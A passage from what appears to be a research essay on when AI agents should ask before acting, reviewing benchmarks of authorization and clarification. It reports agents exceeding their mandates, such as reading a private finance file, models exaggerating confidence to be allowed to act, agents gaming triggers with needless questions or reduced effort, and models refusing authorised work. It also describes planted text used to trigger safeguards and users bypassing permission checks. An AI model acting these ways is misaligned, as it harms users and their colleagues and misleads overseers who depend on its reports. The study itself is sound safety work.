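An agent could also ask more often on complex tasks without any awareness of uncertainty, because complex tasks involve more decisions. An agent with a fixed 2% chance of asking at each decision, however doubtful, would ask at least once in about 10% of tasks with five decisions and 22% of tasks with twelve.

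Task complexity is also a poor guide to mandate uncertainty. "Clean up old branches" is a simple task for a coding agent, but the mandate is unclear. Building a compiler is hard, but the user may have specified exactly what they want. An agent that asked mostly about difficult work could therefore fail to ask about the requests most likely to lead it outside its mandate.

The agent's own stops matter more as people supervise it less closely. In the same data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times, so they were still paying attention. But a user has to notice a problem in time to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to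 supply missing technical context or a correction, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking.

### Oversteps when nothing blocks the agent

Researchers need to know a mandate's limits to test whether agents stay within it by themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, from 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would exceed it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't authorised it to post from their account.

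The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised action, and the agent can always complete the task without it. Every task also puts some pressure on the agent. The request may be vague, an earlier instruction may have expired, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an attacker may have planted a message. The agent can contact a simulated user, played by another language model, who answers questions and refuses unauthorised proposals but never volunteers where the limits are.

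The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built every task around a known type of failure and added pressure to bring it about, and many ordinary tasks involve no such pressure. On the other hand, they counted only the oversteps listed for each task, so the result would miss an agent that exceeded its mandate in some other way. The runs also had a five-minute deadline, which left little time for drift.

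Agents that were better at completing tasks were no better at staying within their limits. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but their average overstep rates ranged from about 15% to 24%. Across all 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero. Agents also overstepped on some tasks they failed. When a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, the model searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing.

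More reasoning made no overall difference. Models overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped about 3 percentage points less often, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 3 points more often. Earlier tests found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Here the same models reasoned for longer, so the two results don't conflict, but neither suggests that more reasoning will make an agent notice its limits.

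The threshold formula implies that an agent should be more careful when an unauthorised action would do more harm. To test whether agents are, the researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks. Each pair involved the same kind of overstep, which would do direct harm in one version, such as exposing private data, and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AgentAbstain had also found that models took little account of whether an action would change anything.

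In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than with a planted malicious message (17.6%). This may be because developers specifically train models to resist planted instructions. A vague request from the real user contains nothing for the model to recognise as an attack.

### Whether asking prevents oversteps

In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the simulated user a question before completing the task. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

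This doesn't prove that asking prevented any oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask. Tasks differ in how visible their limits are, and a visible limit could make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Here is an invented example in which questions have no effect at all:

| | Runs with a question | Oversteps | Runs without | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit easy to see** | 60 | 6 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
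| **Limit hard to see** | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| **Total** | 80 | 12 (15%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

Within each kind of task, agents overstep equally often whether or not they ask. When all tasks are combined, the agents that ask look much safer, and the gap is about as large as in the real data. The researchers' adjustment doesn't rule out this explanation because it doesn't account for how visible each task's limit was.

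Some of the real results fit this explanation. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 66 of 858 runs and overstepped in only one of those, compared with 21.1% of its other runs. Perhaps it asked only when the limit was hard to miss. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort asked far more often, and it overstepped at almost the same rate whether it asked (15.3%) or not (16.8%).

The timing of the questions is another problem. The agent both overstepped and asked the user something in 313 runs, but in 214 of these, every question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. An agent that deleted the server branches and then asked what to do next would count as having asked. Counting such runs as ones where the agent didn't ask would widen the gap but wouldn't make the comparison fair, because an agent that oversteps on its second action has had almost no chance to ask first, while one that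 never oversteps has the whole run to ask.

The simulated user also answers at once and refuses every unauthorised proposal, unlike the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats the link as causal. A more direct test would be to have the harness require a question before the agent's first change in randomly chosen runs. Chance would then decide which agents asked, so any difference in oversteps would be due to the questions.

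Asking probably still helps, since this user refuses when an agent proposes an unauthorised action. But the experiment can't show how much it helps, so it doesn't establish that making agents ask more would cut oversteps by a third.

### Judging an action and taking it

An easier way to test a model is to show it a proposed action and ask whether it should go ahead. Pochampally built DelegationBench to check whether the results of such tests are trustworthy. It has 156 short scenarios and four possible answers: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Because permission and facts have separate answers, the benchmark shows which of the two the model identifies as missing.

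Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs. The two versions in each of the 48 pairs differ in one of four features: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see it. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In one version, the agent would move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days. In the other, it would delete the image permanently. A model that takes these features into account should act less often in one version than in the other.

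Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared ten models' answers with the majority label. The models agreed with it 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. To show that such scores prove little, Pochampally wrote a simple rule after looking at the scenarios. The rule's answer is to ask for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting that a fact is missing, to ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise to act.

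This rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 22 to 34. High agreement can therefore come from reacting to words instead of to what an action would do. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, didn't respond to the change in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes.

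Whether the user had asked for the action had the largest effect on whether the models took it. In one pair of cases, the action was moving a meeting, and the user had asked the agent either to move it or only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and letting other people see the result made almost no difference. The last two results are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs used to measure them also changed something else.

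Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action. The models could ask the user a question at any time. All ten asked questions less often during the tasks than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40.0% to 6.7%.

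The cause isn't clear, because several things changed at once. When a model judges an action, asking for permission is one of the listed answers. When it has a task to do, nothing mentions permission, and the model has to think of the action and notice the problem with it. Wording alone can have a large effect. Presenting the same decision in five equivalent formats changed one small model's rate of acting by as much as 52.5 points, though Claude Opus 4.8's rate changed by only 4.2.

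Other studies that Pochampally cites found a similar gap for dangerous actions. Tang and colleagues found that agents could recognise a command as dangerous when asked directly and still run it during a task. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will stop therefore has to watch it work, because a questionnaire could make it look much more careful than it is.

No model could score perfectly, because the students disagreed with each other. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios, two agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining seven. Each student matched the other two 74% to 80% of the time, so the best model was nearly as close to the majority as a student would be.

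The disagreement between the models and the students was particularly clear when the user hadn't asked for the action. The models treated the lack of a request as a nearly absolute limit, but most students would still have acted in 8 of the 12 scenarios. Some users would be glad if their assistant fixed a calendar conflict it was only supposed to report, while others would be annoyed. The right answer depends on the principal, and training on the average preference can't teach a model what a particular principal wants.

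Models did far better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models a written policy that determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases that called for acting and those that called for asking, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.3% with the policy, though it had asked in only 4.2% of its own tasks without one. Most of the policy tests were short synthetic cases, so they don't show whether a model would still follow the policy an hour into a task.

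### Acting too freely and stopping too often

The students' labels also allow a comparison of the two kinds of mistake. These figures are for models judging actions, before they had to carry out any tasks:

| Model | Acted when most students would not | Held back when most students would act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
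| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

Every model took some unauthorised actions and held back some acceptable ones, so a single setting for caution wouldn't fix both mistakes. Making GPT-5.6 Sol more cautious would prevent some of its unauthorised actions, but it already holds back a fifth of acceptable actions and would then hold back more. AgentAbstain's paired tasks penalise both mistakes for this reason.

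In most tests, coding agents have shown too little caution. OverEager, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues that Pochampally cites, found that agents often went beyond what vague instructions covered, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reported a similar result with UnderSpecBench. In two other tests, models were too cautious. In SteerBench-Work, by Serdar and Mertayak, models judged proposed actions and wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. AgentBoundary, by Yang and colleagues, varies how risky an action looks independently of whether the agent has permission. Models blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

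One possible explanation is that models react more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether anyone authorised it. Such a model would refuse to erase a test database that the user had told it to erase, but would tidy a colleague's folder without permission. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped about as often when doing so was harmful as when it wasn't. Models may also be less cautious when carrying out a task than when only judging an action, because holding back could keep them from finishing the task.

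Users complain about agents that overstep and about agents that ask unnecessary questions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect, and found 6,623. In 7.5% of these, the agent had gone beyond the task, and in another 4.2% it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints about unnecessary questions. Another 4.5% were about agents that stopped before the work was done, but this category covers stopping for any reason, including mistakenly believing the task was complete.

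Complaints about questions the agent failed to ask outnumbered complaints about unnecessary ones by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't measure how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no relation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it.

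Survey participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, while bypassing a security control averaged 4.24. They considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. Users see every needless question but may never learn that the agent skipped a necessary one, so the Reddit posts probably understate that failure. The low rating for needless questions supports setting $c$, the cost of asking, fairly low in the threshold formula, but it doesn't account for how repeated questions can wear down a reviewer's attention.

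Participants also described how they would prevent a failure from recurring. The most common suggestion was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of suggestions from people who had experienced the failure. For agents that exceeded their authority, people tended to suggest changing permissions, which is more reliable than changing instructions because the harness can enforce permissions.

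### What to leave to the model

A model's judgement is most useful for raising doubts that the harness can't detect. Anthropic describes the stops an agent makes on its own as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. A harness should normally accept these stops, since an unnecessary question usually does little harm, and it can log such questions so that developers can reduce them later.

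The harness shouldn't treat the lack of a question as evidence that the agent has permission. An agent that never asks may have good reason to be confident, or it may have missed the limit. One successful test is also weak evidence about the next run. Zhang and colleagues ran a sample of their tasks three times with every combination of model and harness. The agent overstepped at least once in 175 of the 720 pairs of task and agent, and it completed the task within its limits all three times in only 458.

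Developers and principals can get better results from a model by turning vague limits into explicit rules. A model can follow "ask before deleting anything on a shared server" without having to notice its own uncertainty, which "ask when you are unsure" requires. The harness also has to keep repeating the rule, because a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 within a few turns.

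Where a mistake would be permanent, the harness should enforce the rule itself. For many agents, a person might be able to approve every irreversible action with few interruptions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the actions from limited context, and the share would be much higher for an agent that mostly sends emails.

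Nobody can write a rule for every situation, so some limits will still depend on the model. A user who asks for help preparing a surprise party may not tell the agent to avoid emailing the guest of honour. A permission system is unlikely to block that address, and sending one email looks routine. Unless the harness requires approval for all outgoing mail, the model has to realise that it should ask first.

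## How triggers are avoided, set off on purpose or switched off

A trigger that works in testing can stop working once someone gains from it firing or not firing. *Trigger gaming* is behaviour that makes a trigger fire, or prevents it from firing, for reasons other than the doubt it is meant to detect. It doesn't require bad intent. An agent may sound sure because training rewarded it for doing so, and a user may turn off a prompt just to get work done. Protesters have also stopped driverless cars on purpose.

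### Rewards that favour confidence

In the branch example, the agent puts the probability that the user meant the server at 0.4. Suppose the harness relies on the agent's stated confidence and lets it delete without asking at 0.98 or above, and that training gives the agent one point for doing what the user wanted and nothing for asking, because nobody is there to reply. If the agent states 0.4, the harness asks and the agent earns nothing, whereas stating 0.98 lets it delete and earn 0.4 points on average. Training therefore favours stating 0.98, even if the agent has no information about the threshold.

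Tests of language models create the same pressure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

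Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a target of 0.98 the deduction is 49 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 98% sure. This is equivalent to the threshold formula, because subtracting one point from every outcome gives a right action 0 points, a question −1 and a wrong action −50.

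Someone has to choose the target for the remedy to work. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the application and the user. Their definition of an error also doesn't account for hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones but means land lines. A wrong guess about what a user means by "old branches" comes from missing the same kind of context, so a test of mandates must also include a record of what the user meant.

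Reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. With confidence that high, a trigger set to fire below 0.98 would stop very little.

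Earlier methods that added a reward for accurate confidence made models less overconfident but also worse at mathematics. Ma and colleagues instead gave separate rewards to the reasoning and confidence parts of the output. This cut the calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training on correctness alone. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after such training, stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. A threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence.

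Developers can also reward good questions directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear. The agent usually discovers these gaps only after it has started work, and it can ask a simulated colleague about them. Leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with complete information, but only 4% to 24% if they had to judge when to ask.

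Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming. Building such tasks takes human labour, and each one went through five or six rounds of review.

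### Scoring the stated confidence

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster points based on the stated probability and what then happens. It is *strictly proper* if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score is the standard example. If $r$ is the stated probability and $\omega$ is 1 when the user did mean the server and 0 otherwise, the score is $-(r-\omega)^2$. For an agent whose real estimate is $p$, the expected score is

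$$-(r-p)^2 - p(1-p),$$

which is highest when $r = p$.

This works only if the forecaster doesn't care what anyone does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who uses the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. An agent has a similar conflict of interest if its stated confidence also determines whether it may act.

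The table gives the agent's expected reward in the branch example, where its real estimate is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.98:

| What training rewards | States 0.40, so the harness asks | States 0.98, so the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| One point for doing what the user wanted | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Both added together | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| One point if right, minus 49 if wrong | 0 | −29 |

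The Brier score alone makes honesty the better choice, but adding the reward for finishing reverses this. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that the problem is general. An agent gains by exaggerating whenever the reward for being allowed to act exceeds $w(0.98-p)^2$, where $w$ is the weight on the Brier score and $p$ is how sure the agent really is. With a weight of 1, this threshold is 0.336 for an agent that is 40% sure, 0.078 for one that is 70% sure, and 0.0064 for one that is 90% sure.

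A developer could try to correct for exaggeration by raising the threshold. Suppose the weights lead agents to exaggerate by up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 then admits only agents that are at least 70% sure. But admitting only agents that are at least 98% sure would take a threshold of 1.08, and an agent can't state a confidence above 1. Raising the threshold can enforce a 98% requirement only if the reward for acting is at most 0.0004 of the weight on accuracy ($0.02^2$), so it fails for the actions that most need a strict threshold.

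Lovén and colleagues checked the effect by sampling 32 answers to each of 100 tasks from a small model and selecting the one with the highest score, which rewarded accurate confidence and added a bonus if confidence reached a threshold of 0.7. On tasks where the model's real success rate was below 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. When the bonus was removed, selection made the confidence more accurate. They selected from existing answers and didn't train the model, so the experiment shows what the incentive favours but not how fast a model would learn it.

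A model may also exaggerate its confidence without special training. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success on each task and that it would earn a fee whenever the user delegated the task to it. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game doubled the gap between its confidence and accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. When it stated confidence of 90% or more, it was right 74.0% of the time, down from 86.8% outside the game.

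Users can't fully protect themselves by discounting what the model claims. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the exaggeration destroyed 68% of what users could have gained from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information the exaggeration had removed from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated couldn't recover that part.

In principle, a payment that cancels the forecaster's interest in the decision restores honesty. But Boutilier shows that calculating this payment requires knowing what the forecaster wants, and a developer seldom knows how strongly training has made a model favour acting. The 49-point penalty avoids this problem by scoring the decision to act instead of the model's stated confidence. It still works as intended only if acting earns no other reward. An extra 10 points for every finished task, right or wrong, would lower the effective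 threshold for acting from 0.98 to 0.78.

All these methods also require knowing whether the agent was right. A mathematics answer can be checked against a key, but often nobody knows whether a user meant the server until somebody asks them.

### Signals the agent does not write

A more robust remedy is to have something other than the agent estimate the probability. Lovén and colleagues suggest a separate model that gets no reward when the agent acts, and so has no incentive to exaggerate. Claude Code's classifier applies a related idea by not reading the agent's own text. But the second model needs as much information as the agent has. With less, it will misjudge cases near the threshold and let through actions that should have been stopped.

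Records can be better evidence than any model's estimate, provided the agent can't alter them. Suppose a harness treats a branch as the user's own if the user's account changed it last. An agent working under that account could make a colleague's branch look like the user's by saving a small correction to it. The harness should therefore use the records as they stood before the task began.

Audits of randomly chosen decisions can show whether a trigger has stopped firing for the wrong reasons. Ordinarily, the harness asks the user only when the agent's confidence is low, so nobody checks the confident decisions. An audit asks about some of those too. By a bound that Lovén and colleagues use, 77 audits are enough to tell whether an agent that states 0.98 confidence is right 98% or 70% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about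 2,400 audits.

If an agent takes 100 confident actions a week and the harness audits one in 20, the first comparison takes about 15 weeks and the second over nine years. A developer who pools audits across many users can finish much sooner, though the average could hide a problem that affects only a few users. Each audit also takes some of the user's attention, and a user who approves everything will make a bad agent look good.

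An audit changes an agent's behaviour only if it has consequences. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) assumes that audits penalise a dishonest forecaster, but notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fine would not deter a coding agent, but its developer can use the audit results to retrain it, and the harness can stop accepting the agent's stated confidence for the kind of action that failed the audit.

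### Needless questions

If training penalises oversteps but not questions, the safest policy for an agent is to ask about everything. An agent that asks separately about each of 31 branches appears careful but leaves the user to judge every action. If a deletion then goes wrong, the log will show that the user approved it.

An agent can also avoid triggers by doing less. Lovén and colleagues describe a policy that replaces the best action with an easier one the agent is sure about. An agent following this policy reports its confidence honestly and never needs approval, but it is less helpful. If asked to clean up old branches, it might delete one obviously abandoned branch on the user's machine and report that it had finished.

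Trinh and colleagues use a measure that penalises an agent for asking too few questions or too many. It is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve and the share of its questions that concern a real gap, so it is low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five scores 80% for gaps resolved, 8% for relevant questions and 14.5% overall.

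Training can reduce needless questions without making agents less successful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), training cut requests for clarification from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks and from 13.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model did as well as GPT-5 on vague programming requests but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The model was trained to favour questions that mattered to the task and that users could answer.

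It is hard to decide which questions were needless. A fairer test than whether the user said yes is whether something the user had already said settled the matter. When the agent asks for permission, the yes may be what gives it authority.

### Stops forced from outside

In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel found that it could disable Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing a traffic cone on the hood. According to Taylor's *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023), the group was campaigning against the expansion of the two companies' services. KQED describes a car sitting immobile with its side lights flashing orange. The car stayed there until somebody removed the cone. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of such incidents within a few months.

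Neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone disables the cars. Stopping seems a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the hood, which might be blocking a sensor. But the designers evidently assumed that this would happen only by accident, and therefore rarely. Someone can place a cone on purpose in seconds, and the company then has to send a person to the car. Mission Local followed four activists on bicycles who set out at about 9:30 one July evening and reached their third car at 10:40.

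KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the protests "vandalism". Making the cars less sensitive would be a poor remedy, because a car that ignores a cone on its hood might also ignore something that matters. Punishing the activists would leave the trigger unchanged, but they were anonymous and would first have to be caught. The protests didn't achieve their immediate aim, as California's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

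Security researchers have similarly used planted text to make language models' safeguards refuse harmless requests. A cone stops one car at a time, but if a harness stops all work whenever it finds a suspicious instruction, one line in a shared file could stop every agent that reads the file.

An attacker gains less if the agent can still do useful work in the reduced mode. In Claude Code's auto mode, a suspicious passage only leads to a warning, and Anthropic notes that a wrongly blocked action sets the agent back by a single retry. In the branch example, an attacker who made the agent uncertain about the server would delay the deletions there, but the agent could still clean up the user's machine and prepare the list. Attackers have much more reason to force a stop that covers everything the agent does and that only a person can lift.

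A hijacked agent can also misuse a reduced mode that still allows useful work. If it can still read files and draft messages, it could gather private data while it waits. A harness can limit this by cutting off only what the suspicious text could have influenced, but it then has to trace that influence, which is hard once the agent has paraphrased the text. If the agent holds secrets, a full stop may be worth the risk that someone will trigger it deliberately.

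### Users who turn the checks off

The simplest way for users to defeat a trigger is to disable it. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are harmless, but 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, since a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

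False alarms explain much of this. Suppose one action in 1,000 is an overstep and the harness asks about every action. The user then answers 999 needless questions for each useful one. By the threshold formula, asking about an action that is 99.9% likely to be authorised is worthwhile only if a mistake would be at least as bad as answering 1,000 questions. Users reasonably tire of this, but the rule they write to stop the harmless prompts also stops the one about the server.

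A user is entitled to widen an agent's mandate, but a permission rule is weak evidence that they have done so if they wrote it for a narrower purpose. For example, a user who allows every Python program so that the tests can run hasn't agreed to let one delete branches. A user also can't give an agent authority over work that belongs to colleagues.

The best remedy is to raise fewer false alarms. At the same rate of one overstep in 1,000, the first stage of auto mode's classifier would raise about 90 false alarms for each real one, while both stages together would raise about five. A user who knows that one alarm in six is real has a reason to read each alarm. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action.

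The drawback is that the classifier misses some of what it should catch. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The broad rules that auto mode sets aside also apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, and Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

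Harnesses could also make exemptions expire, for example at the end of a session, or limit them to one project. Administrators can already turn off some modes. But a check that is too hard to bypass may lead users to run the command by hand or use a different tool. For actions that auto mode never allows, Anthropic lets users either switch modes or run the command themselves. This seems a sensible compromise, because the user then has to take a deliberate step for that particular action.

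### Vendors who want fewer interruptions

Companies that sell agents have reasons to loosen a threshold, even if nobody in the company intends anything reckless. Customers notice every interruption, while oversteps are rare and may harm somebody who isn't a customer. If a question does 1 unit of harm and an unauthorised deletion does 50, the threshold is 0.98. A vendor that counts each question as 5, because annoyed customers leave, will set it at 0.9. If the vendor also ignores 40 of the 50 units of harm from a deletion because they fall on the user's colleagues, the threshold drops to 0.5.

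Fewer interruptions have commercial value. Anthropic says that its team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt it may have been more productive anyway. Waymo also made its cars more decisive after their requests for help overwhelmed its staff. Neither case shows that a company lowered its standards for profit, since a threshold can also be too strict. An outsider would need to see both the false alarms and the misses to tell whether a company lowered its standards or corrected an overly strict threshold.

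Publishing both figures would help, particularly if the vendor can't tune its product to the test. Apollo Research did this on a small scale by keeping a set of invented attacks hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Such tests cost money, and outsiders have to keep writing new ones as products and attacks change.

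Customers could set the threshold themselves, but they also dislike interruptions, and the person who saves time by avoiding them may not be the one who loses work. Whoever is responsible for a shared server should therefore set its threshold. That person will probably choose a stricter one than most users would like, and some clean-ups will have to wait for an answer.
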